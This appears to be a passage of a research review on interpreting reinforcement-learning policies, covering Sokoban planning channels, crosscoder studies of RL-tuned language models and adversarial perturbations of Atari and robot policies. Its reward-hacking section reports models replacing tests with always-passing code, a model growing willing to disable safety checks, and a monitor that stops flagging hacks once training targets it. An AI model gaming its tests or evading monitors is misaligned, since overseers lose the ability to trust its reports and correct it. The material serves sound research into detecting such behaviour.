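To test whether such clusters are related to behaviour, the researchers trained agents with the cheese placed uniformly at random. Most of these agents also treated one or two directions differently, but which ones varied from run to run. For each position, they recorded the activations **a** before moving the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse and **a**′ afterwards. They then added s(**a**′ − **a**) to the original activations and found the smallest s that stopped the agent from walking towards the cheese. In the second dense layer, the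 directions that stood out needed a larger s than the others in 76 per cent of 79 runs.

The evidence for an inherited routine is weaker. In another group, some agents skipped phase 2, so the idea predicts that they would have less of this asymmetry, but they had more. Directions could also be hard to steer away from even when their susceptibilities looked ordinary. The method found real differences between policies that behave alike, but it does not yet explain them. These differences may not matter to an adversary outside the network, since resistance to edited activations does not necessarily carry over to unusual mazes.

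### Probing for plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible, and the player has to think ahead. Researchers had noticed that a recurrent network called DRC behaves as if it thinks ahead, although nobody gave it a model of how the game works. It solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before moving.

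The network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times for every move. Each layer has 32 channels, and every channel has one activation for each square of the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer may be "never". Researchers can only label a square after the episode has finished, so the probes predict the future from present activations.

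The simplest probes took only the 32 activations at the square in question as input, and did far better than probes given the observation instead. Including the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved them. So the network stores its plan for a square in the activations at that square. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that was blocked. If the agent had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with each pass through the layers.

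To find out whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

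| Layer | Agent takes the long route | With random vectors | Agent pushes a box along the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors, used as controls, often succeeded, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it. But the probes' vectors did much better, and the agent still solved the level. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan rather than merely carrying information about its future moves.

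### Reading the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan can be read directly from the network's channels, without a probe. They examined all 96 channels by hand in another network with the same architecture. Many are what they call path channels, which each represent one direction of movement. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right from there.

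Of the 59 path channels, 20 represent box movements, 10 represent agent movements, and 29 combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others later moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times. The other 37 channels include eight for the next move, eight mostly for targets and other objects, and 21 that the researchers could not label.

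The researchers tested this division by removing the information a channel carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute its activations from the current observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3 per cent. Path channels therefore carry most of the long-term plan, but the others also hold information the network uses.

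In a second test, they edited channels according to their labels to change which action the agent took. The table shows how often this worked for each group and for the probes from earlier work.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
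| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels score low partly because they affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was pushing one. This cannot fully explain the difference between 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Training a probe does not discourage this, since such channels improve its predictions.

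### How the network builds a path

Because each path channel has a clear meaning, the researchers could also interpret the weights that connect the channels. These weights are arranged in small grids called kernels, which determine how a square's activation depends on its neighbours.

In a simplified example, a box is in column 1 of a corridor and a target is in column 6. The agent has to push the box right from each of columns 1 to 5, so the finished plan is five active squares in a "box right" channel. Kernels that detect boxes and targets first activate the two ends of the path, columns 1 and 5. Plan-extension kernels then copy activation to the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Columns 2 and 4 become active, then column 3, where the two halves meet. The forward kernel would also activate column 6, but the target contributes a negative amount there, which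 stops the path.

If the route bends, other kernels pass the activation from one direction's channel to another's, such as from "box right" to "box down". These turning kernels are weaker than the straight ones, so the network tends to continue a path in a straight line until something blocks it. When two routes are possible, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, and a slightly stronger route soon eliminates the other.

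The same kernels let the network abandon a bad path. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and followed one branch into a wall. The wall produced a strong negative activation, which the kernels passed back along the path just as they pass on positive ones. This weakened the path all the way to the junction, and the plan then followed the other branch to the box. When the researchers made the activations at the wall positive, the network planned a route through it. Across 512 levels, the same edit prevented this pruning in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones, where negative activations also have other uses.

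This comes close to explaining how the weights turn an observation into an action, which is the most demanding kind of interpretation. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, had similar path channels and kernels.

### Why large levels fail

The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. Earlier work had shown that it can solve larger boards but fails on some simple designs. For example, it solves a zigzag corridor on boards up to 15 by 15 but not on bigger ones.

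Taufeeque and colleagues' account of the kernels explains this. The activation weakens as a path grows, and on a large board it fades before the two halves meet. Suppose, to simplify, that each square passes on 80 per cent of its activation. Then 11 per cent is left after 10 squares, and only 0.1 per cent after 30. If we multiply the kernels by 1.2, each square passes on 96 per cent, and 29 per cent is left after 30 squares. If we multiply them by 1.4, each square passes on 112 per cent, so activation grows along the path and bad routes no longer die out.

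The real network behaved much like this. With the relevant kernels multiplied by 1.2, it solved zigzags up to 25 by 25 and another level at 40 by 40, which the original network had failed. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4. However, the detailed account in the appendix gives it as 1.2 and says that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and other activations became chaotic, so 1.2 is more believable. The network's final layers cannot handle large boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that chooses the same action 77.9 per cent of the time. The results on large boards therefore apply to the planning layers, not the complete policy.

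The account does not yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Sometimes moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, makes the network choose a different and worse plan, and the researchers do not know why. These cases would interest an adversary more than the ones the researchers can explain.

### Grids and squares

The Sokoban work shows that people can interpret at least some policies trained by reinforcement learning. It also weakens the claim that policies are harder to interpret than classifiers. Taufeeque and colleagues believe that theirs is the most detailed description of any network of this complexity. They note that researchers have labelled the features of an image classifier very thoroughly but have explained only a small part of it in terms of weights.

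But Sokoban is an unusually favourable case for finding plans. The rules are few, the right concepts are fairly easy to guess, and each position in a hidden layer corresponds to one square of the board. The network can therefore represent a plan made of local moves square by square, like arrows on a map. The maze network's 16 by 16 channels also map onto the 25 by 25 game grid, though less exactly. In a driving policy, by contrast, the car ahead has no fixed position in the frame, and there is no obvious place in the hidden layers to look for a plan to overtake it.

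A grid game does not guarantee readable channels either. The Heist policy, for example, had no separate channels for the different keys beyond its first layer. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network without recurrent layers and in a small version of Pac-Man. Both results come from grid games, though, so they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

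Leela, a strong chess-playing network, has a different architecture, with attention layers that can pass information directly between distant squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied it on tactical puzzles and found that a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Changing the activations at the square where that future move ends had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. The paper also identifies an attention head that carries information from later moves back to earlier ones. A form of planning can therefore be read from a network without convolutions, although this network still keeps a separate representation for each square.

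The chess results are also less clear-cut than the Sokoban ones. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) traced Leela's look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves of a sequence, but the effects depended strongly on the kind of puzzle, and in some kinds changing any single attention head did very little. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead in a chess network. If so, finding the planning mechanism does not tell us which move the network will play, just as finding the cheese channels did not tell us whether the agent would go for the cheese.

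### Predicting failures from the mechanism

None of these studies used a policy's internals to predict a new failure that an adversary could cause from outside. Researchers found the cheese channels after they knew that the maze policy runs past the cheese, and the fading activations after they knew that the Sokoban network fails on long corridors. Elliott and colleagues did confirm a prediction they made from internal evidence, but it was about which positions an agent needs in training.

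The reward in Sokoban includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so a good agent should choose short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the network they studied has no obvious measure of a route's length. It seems to choose short routes only because they connect first. If so, it should choose a long route over a short one when enough of the long one is already in place. They tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares to go. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

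This is a small-scale case of goal misgeneralization, because the network selects the path that connects first, which in ordinary levels is usually the shortest. The researchers predicted the failure from the mechanism, and someone watching ordinary games would have had little reason to suspect it. But the researchers had to edit the network's memory to produce it. An attacker would have to design a level that makes a long route connect first, and the agent would then take a few extra steps.

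## What reinforcement learning changes inside a language model

A language model trained by reinforcement learning can be compared with an earlier, interpretable version of the same network. Most game-playing policies have no such version because they start from random weights and learn everything from reward. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, which is supervised learning with the actual next token as the label. Many developers then continue training the same network by reinforcement learning. The network is now a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose actions are the tokens it writes. The reward might depend on whether its final answer is correct or its code passes some tests.

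Researchers can therefore run the same text through a language model before and after reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning makes representations hard to interpret, features that people could interpret beforehand should become harder to interpret afterwards.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations **x** and computes

**z** = σ(W **x** + **b**), **x̂** = D **z** + **c**

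The list **z** has more entries than **x**, but the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of **z** measures how strongly that direction is present. These directions are the autoencoder's features, and together they form its dictionary. Training makes the following quantity small:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ z(i)

The first term favours accurate reconstruction and the second favours using few features. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of **z**.

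For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, which gives a penalty of 2.8λ. They also equal twice the third direction, which gives a penalty of only 2λ, so training favors the single feature. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it.

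Two autoencoders trained separately on two versions of a model learn unrelated dictionaries, so feature 12 in one has nothing to do with feature 12 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for both versions. It computes a single list **f** from both sets of activations, then reconstructs each set with its own matrix. Each feature therefore has one activation but two directions, **d**(base) and **d**(tuned). Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compare the lengths of the two:

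N = ‖**d**(tuned)‖ / ( ‖**d**(base)‖ + ‖**d**(tuned)‖ )

A value near 0 means tuning has removed the feature, a value near 0.5 means the two models share it, and a value near 1 means only the tuned model uses it.

### Tool calls in a small model

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compared the language model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. A tool call is a block of structured text that names a program, such as one that splits a list, and supplies its inputs.

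They trained 48 crosscoders on a mixture of web text and tool-use examples. Twelve were standard, and the other 36 reserved part of the dictionary for each model by preventing the features in that part from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. They also varied the dictionary's size, the number of features that could be active at once, the size of the reserved part and the penalties on using features.

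They then replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and tested it on 100 new prompts.

| Model | Correct tool, original activations | Correct tool, reconstructed activations (average of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 19% | 50.1% |
| Base model | 0% | 6.8% |

The crosscoder caused the gain of 31.1 percentage points in the first row, while reinforcement learning accounts for the difference between 0 and 19 per cent. All 48 crosscoders improved the trained model, perhaps because limiting the number of active features removes activity that interferes with tool calls. Half of the crosscoders' training text was about tool use, which may also have biased the reconstructions toward it.

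The base model's gain suggests that the shared features carry some information about which tool to choose. But the base model never produced the required format with any of the crosscoders. This fits the finding that many of the features reserved for the trained model respond to formatting, such as the marker that opens a tool call. Amplifying one of these features in the trained model raised its score by 65 points on 40 prompts. With a standard crosscoder, a similar effect took 33 features.

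The score is a weak measure of skill, though, because any call that names a tool listed in the prompt counts as correct. In one example, the prompt listed seven tools and the model sensibly asked what the user wanted. With the feature amplified, the model made up a user who wanted to split a list, called the tool for that, and received a full score. The feature seems to control how readily the model calls a tool, useful or not. Text that strongly activates the feature might trigger needless calls, which would be worth testing.

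The study covers one pair of models and one task, and the researchers did not repeat their best steering results on new prompts. They also did not look for a prompt that would get the base model to call tools, so its score of 0 per cent may understate what it can do.

### How much changes

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on example answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread across the layers and were nearly full-rank, meaning that they spanned almost all the directions available in each weight matrix.

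Rounding explains part of this. The models store their weights in a 16-bit format in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost, so a weight of 0.5 stays the same if the change is below about 0.002. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), reinforcement learning produces updates for most weights, but its low learning rates make them too small to survive rounding. The paper cites an experiment in which training at full precision eliminated the effect. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only makes a real bias more visible, since the updates fall on the most important weights in each matrix less often than chance would predict.

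Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that so little changes because reinforcement learning trains a model on text close to what it would write anyway. They saw similarly little change in supervised training on a selection of the model's own answers. If they are right, how much a model changes depends more on the source of the training text than on the use of a reward.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the features of two versions of the same base model, trained on identical mathematical data, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning created many features that the base model didn't use and removed some that it did, while reinforcement learning did little of either. Reinforcement learning also did less damage to other abilities. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, scores on a test of common sense fell from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent after supervised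 fine-tuning, but only to 76.1 per cent after reinforcement learning.

To explain why training on mathematics also improved results elsewhere, the researchers took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the trained model across five tests. They found 50 in one model and 16 in the other. Silencing these features made the trained models fail 14 to 46 per cent of the questions, and amplifying them let the base models answer 12 to 56 per cent correctly. However, the base models had originally got all of these questions wrong, so changing an answer could not lower their score. On a question with four options, switching from a wrong answer to a random different one gives the right answer a third of the time. The amplification results would therefore be convincing only if amplifying random features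 corrected far fewer answers.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied 13 checkpoints of a smaller model as it trained on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations from all the checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning across them. About ten features accounted for most of the change, and the changes were largest near the output. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps. One of the features that weakened responded to the objects and units in a problem.

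The researchers then added the strengthened directions to the base model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of the early improvement came from putting answers where the grader checks for them. Training for 2,000 more steps improved the mathematics, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

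### New abilities or old ones

A model may fail a problem on its first attempt and still be able to solve it. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 5 per cent chance per attempt, 64 attempts succeed at least once 96 per cent of the time.

Du and colleagues found 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning had only made the right answers more likely. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites earlier work in which base models solved more problems than their trained versions when both had hundreds of attempts at each problem. It concludes that reinforcement learning mostly helps models to finish in time and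 succeed more reliably, and rarely lets them solve new problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes the gain to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a training scheme that raised pass@256 above the base model's level in three model families. The scheme gave the model a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of its ability, then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model had learned. The teacher may have supplied the new reasoning, but the finished policy could still do things that the base model could not. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a model can already do,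 but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of what a base model can do, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns, because a model given 256 attempts can sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. Most of the detailed feature comparisons use small models and short training, so they do not establish how much reinforcement learning can add.

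If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more common, a developer worried about vulnerabilities could find the relevant features in the base model before this training starts, then monitor them as it proceeds.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a reward is measured, for example by rewriting tests instead of fixing the code they check. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models edit the tests that graded them. The models first wrote new tests that their own code failed, then tried to solve the problems legitimately. When that earned too little reward, they went back to editing the tests, replacing them with code that always passes.

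The researchers had computed a "shortcut" direction from pairs of ordinary sentences unrelated to programming. A randomly chosen hack scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen other attempt 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance). Directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57. When the researchers recomputed the shortcut direction after training, its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99. Reinforcement learning had hardly altered the models' representation of shortcuts, even though it changed how often they took them.

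*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the best evidence that developers can prepare for such a weakness before it appears. Ustaomeroglu and Qu started with GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never hacked its coding tests. Another model wrote examples of hacking, of considering a hack but rejecting it, and of honest work. The researchers ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B and trained a monitor on its activations. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the monitor compresses the activations seen so far into a short list of numbers, one of which indicates hacking.

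They froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. It flagged every response that contained a hack, out of 553 responses in total, and 14 that officially did not, although ten of those 14 included passages about hacking. The AUC for individual tokens was 0.995, but this excludes passages in which the model only considered a hack, which are probably the hardest to classify. Adjusting the activations whenever the monitor's score was high reduced hacking from 37.5 per cent of 64 problems to none. The model still solved the 12 problems it had solved honestly before, plus two more, but it left more problems unanswered.

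The monitor also worked as part of the reward. In three training runs with a penalty for flagged text, hacking stayed close to zero for twice the original training time. A simple linear probe did about as well. But when the researchers trained the model directly to lower the monitor's score, the monitor eventually stopped flagging even known hacks. Developers who train against a monitor this way may lose the ability to detect hacking.

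The researchers already knew about this weakness, since their examples depicted known flaws in the tests. Foreseeing hacking that spreads to other behaviour would be more useful. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a harmless case of such spread. An agent that earned 0.02 points per message began to send duplicates, then started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Two sparse autoencoder features tracked the two habits, and a keyword search confirmed both.

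In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model at OpenAI that had learned through reinforcement learning to hack its coding tests about 80 per cent of the time. The model scored 0 per cent on their main test for malicious behaviour, but it had become more willing to disable safety checks and to answer confidently when it lacked the tools it needed.

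Their internal evidence comes from a different model, GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned on examples of hacking instead of training it by reinforcement learning. This model scored 0 per cent on the main test, but a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to quotes from morally dubious characters was more active in it than in a control model. In a related experiment, this feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while malicious behaviour appeared only when the bad share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

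The feature therefore gave an early warning, but for supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and the researchers had chosen it because it controlled malicious behaviour they already knew about. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) has a similar limitation, since it uses sparse autoencoders to detect hacking in models fine-tuned on examples of it.

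### Unstable dictionaries and inherited features

The features a crosscoder finds depend on its design and settings as well as on the model. In the tool-calling study, the gain from reconstruction ranged from 7 to 64 percentage points across the 48 crosscoders. For one design, allowing 160 active features instead of 45 raised the gain from 24 to 64 points. The features reserved for the trained model also formed a separate cluster, but this cluster disappeared in a standard crosscoder with the same settings. Shportko and colleagues conclude that reserving features for the trained model had created the cluster.

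Benchmarks do not reliably show which sparse autoencoder is better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six common evaluations and advised against using two of them, partly because their scores could fall as an autoencoder trained. In a comparison of four similar designs, a different design ranked first on several of the scores for each of three random seeds.

Researchers can also mislabel a feature. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) examined features that seemed to separate good reasoning from bad. These features mostly tracked whether the model had finished its answer, and a classifier given only the words achieved an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83. Steering experiments and simple text baselines can reveal some of these mistakes.

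These language models had interpretable features before they received any reward, so even perfect dictionaries would not show whether policies are harder to interpret than classifiers. The diversity hypothesis would predict such features, because pretraining text is far more varied than a video game. DuPlessie's DQNs, which learned *Ms. Pac-Man* from scratch, had fewer interpretable features than language models. The comparisons show that reinforcement learning can leave interpretable features intact, but not that it would produce them by itself.

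A dictionary learned from the base model can help a defender study what the fine-tuned model inherited, but it may have no feature for anything new that reinforcement learning creates. Wang and colleagues could use such a dictionary because their fine-tuning was brief and changed little, and they expect that longer training might require crosscoders.

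## Small perturbations of what a policy observes

In most of the work so far, researchers looked inside a policy to find out what it might do. Those who study adversarial perturbations start instead from a failure that anyone with access to the observations can cause, and look for the property of the policy that makes it possible. The attacks came from image classification, where a change too small to see can make a network mislabel a picture. Huang and colleagues were among the first to try them on policies.

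### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose an attacker may change every pixel by at most ε. For a classifier with weights θ, image x, correct label y and loss J, the fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how the loss responds to each pixel. The attack raises a pixel by ε if this increases the loss and lowers it by ε if not.

A policy has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained policy plays well and used its most probable action as y. The attack therefore pushes the policy away from the action it would have taken. A DQN needs an extra step because it always takes the action with the highest estimated value. A tiny change to the frame usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues used softmax to turn the estimates into probabilities, but only to compute the attack.

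For example, a policy might see a frame with three pixels and choose "up" when 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ is positive and "down" when it is negative. On the frame (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) the sum is 0.1, so the policy goes up. With ε = 0.02, the attack changes the frame to (0.48, 0.42, 0.28). The sum is now −0.02, so the policy goes down. Random changes of the same size would usually change the sum less, because their effects would partly cancel.

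The 2017 experiments covered four Atari games and three algorithms: DQN, the actor-critic method A3C, and TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. This is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the frame in that format would erase the perturbation. An attacker would have to alter the input after the program has converted the image for the network.

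DQN policies were generally easier to attack than the other two kinds. That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since it used at most three networks per game and algorithm.

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who could not see the victim's weights and instead computed perturbations on a policy of their own. These attacks were weaker, especially when the attacker's policy was trained with a different algorithm, but in most games they still greatly reduced the victim's performance. Attacks that changed a few pixels by a large amount were almost as effective when transferred between algorithms. One such attack on Pong drew a fake ball below the real one, which might well fool any policy that tracks the ball.

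### Timing and long-run reward

Unlike a classifier's mistakes, a policy's mistakes affect the situations it faces next. If an attack gives a driving policy a 1 per cent chance of steering off the road at each step, the car has a 63 per cent chance of leaving the road within 100 steps.

An attacker can also choose when to perturb the observations. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked an A3C agent playing Pong. Perturbing every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per game, had little effect. Perturbing only when the agent's own value estimate was above a threshold, which meant it was close to winning a point, took about 120 frames per game and was much more effective. In another test, they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and also applied it to the frames in between. This worked as well as computing one for every frame, so a perturbation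 computed for one frame was still effective several frames later.

Pushing the agent away from its preferred action at every step can do less harm than other attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a grid where the routes to the best and the worst square both go right from the same place. An attack that always changes the action stops the agent from going right there, which keeps it away from the worst square. The paper's method first trains a second policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim imitates this policy.

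### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models the problem as a state-adversarial decision process. An adversary replaces the true state s with another state ŝ before the policy sees it. The adversary must choose ŝ from a set B(s), such as all frames that differ from the real one by at most ε in every pixel. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state and the reward still depend on s.

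The value of a policy π against the most harmful adversary satisfies

V(s) = min Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], with the minimum over ŝ in B(s) and the sums over a and s′

Because V(s′) is inside the minimum, this adversary will pass up immediate damage if waiting does more harm.

If the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which its actions are false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used PPO to train such adversaries against simulated robots. The training required no access to the agent's weights. A four-legged robot called Ant scored 5,687 without interference, 5,261 with random noise and 268 under the strongest earlier attack. The learned adversary made the robot run backwards,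 which lowered its score to −872.

The agent's side of the problem is harder. The 2020 paper proves that there may be no policy that is best in every state, because protecting the agent in one state can make it worse off in another. It also proves that an adversary can lower the value of a state by at most

α × max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), where α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] max |R|

D is the total variation distance, the most the perturbation can change the probability of any set of actions. This bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward, while the values of any two policies differ by at most 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only when perturbations change the action probabilities by less than about one percentage point.

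It does suggest penalising the policy during training for changing its actions under the worst perturbation of each observation. The table compares this with the simpler approach of attacking half of the frames during training. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the score under a ten-step gradient attack with ε = 1/255.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 | 34.0 → 0.0 | 1,308 → 56 |
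| Half of the frames attacked | 10.1 → −21.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| Penalty for changed actions | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 |

Training on attacked frames is a standard defence for classifiers, but here it lowered the ordinary scores and gave no protection.

### Directions shared across frames and games

None of this explains why ordinary policies are so fragile. For classifiers, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attributed the fragility to non-robust features, the useful but fragile patterns described earlier. Training rewards accuracy and does not penalize the network for using them. If this is right, the weakness comes partly from the data, and different networks trained on similar data should share it.

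Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for such sharing in policies trained on Atari games with a variant of DQN. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal term for an environment such as one of these games. Korkmaz computed a perturbation for one random frame, then added it to every frame of a different episode or a different game. The table gives the damage on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a score as low as if the agent always chose the worst action). The random noise was the same size as the perturbations.

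| Game | New perturbation for each frame | One from another episode | One from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Reusing a single borrowed perturbation across frames often did more damage than computing a new one for each frame. In JamesBond, the per-frame perturbations pushed the agent towards a different action each time, and it mostly recovered. The borrowed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

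This sharing depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation. The results above come from a method that favours changing few pixels. With another standard method, perturbations from a different game still scored above 0.9 in RoadRunner and Pong, but below 0.04 in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

Korkmaz argues that when perturbations consistently push a policy towards one action, this is evidence that the policy uses a non-robust feature to choose that action. In CrazyClimber, 71 per cent of the changed decisions went to a single action, but in TimePilot only 19 per cent did. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes the shared directions as a sign that policies are approximately linear.

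Linearity could explain the result without any predictive feature. In a linear policy, each action's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Adding a small multiple of one action's weights to the frame raises that action's score by the same amount on every frame, whether or not the added pattern appears in the game. Korkmaz proves in an appendix that changing the frame in such a direction can ruin a linear policy, while random noise of the same size almost never matters. Korkmaz infers the features from the agents' actions and does not identify anything in the hidden layers that responds to the supposed pattern.

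### What adversarial training does to the sensitivities

If adversarial training removed the fragile features, policies trained that way should not be vulnerable to perturbations computed on ordinary policies. Korkmaz tested this on policies trained with the 2020 penalty. Perturbations computed on an ordinary policy for the same game still caused damage of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. The Pong result seems to conflict with the perfect score in the earlier table, but Korkmaz limited the total size of the perturbation, not the change to each pixel, so some pixels may have changed by more than the policy was trained to withstand.

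Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained policies more directly and found smaller perturbations, within 1/255 per pixel, that also changed the adversarially trained policies' actions. These perturbations had less fine detail and more gradual variation across the frame than those that worked on ordinary policies.

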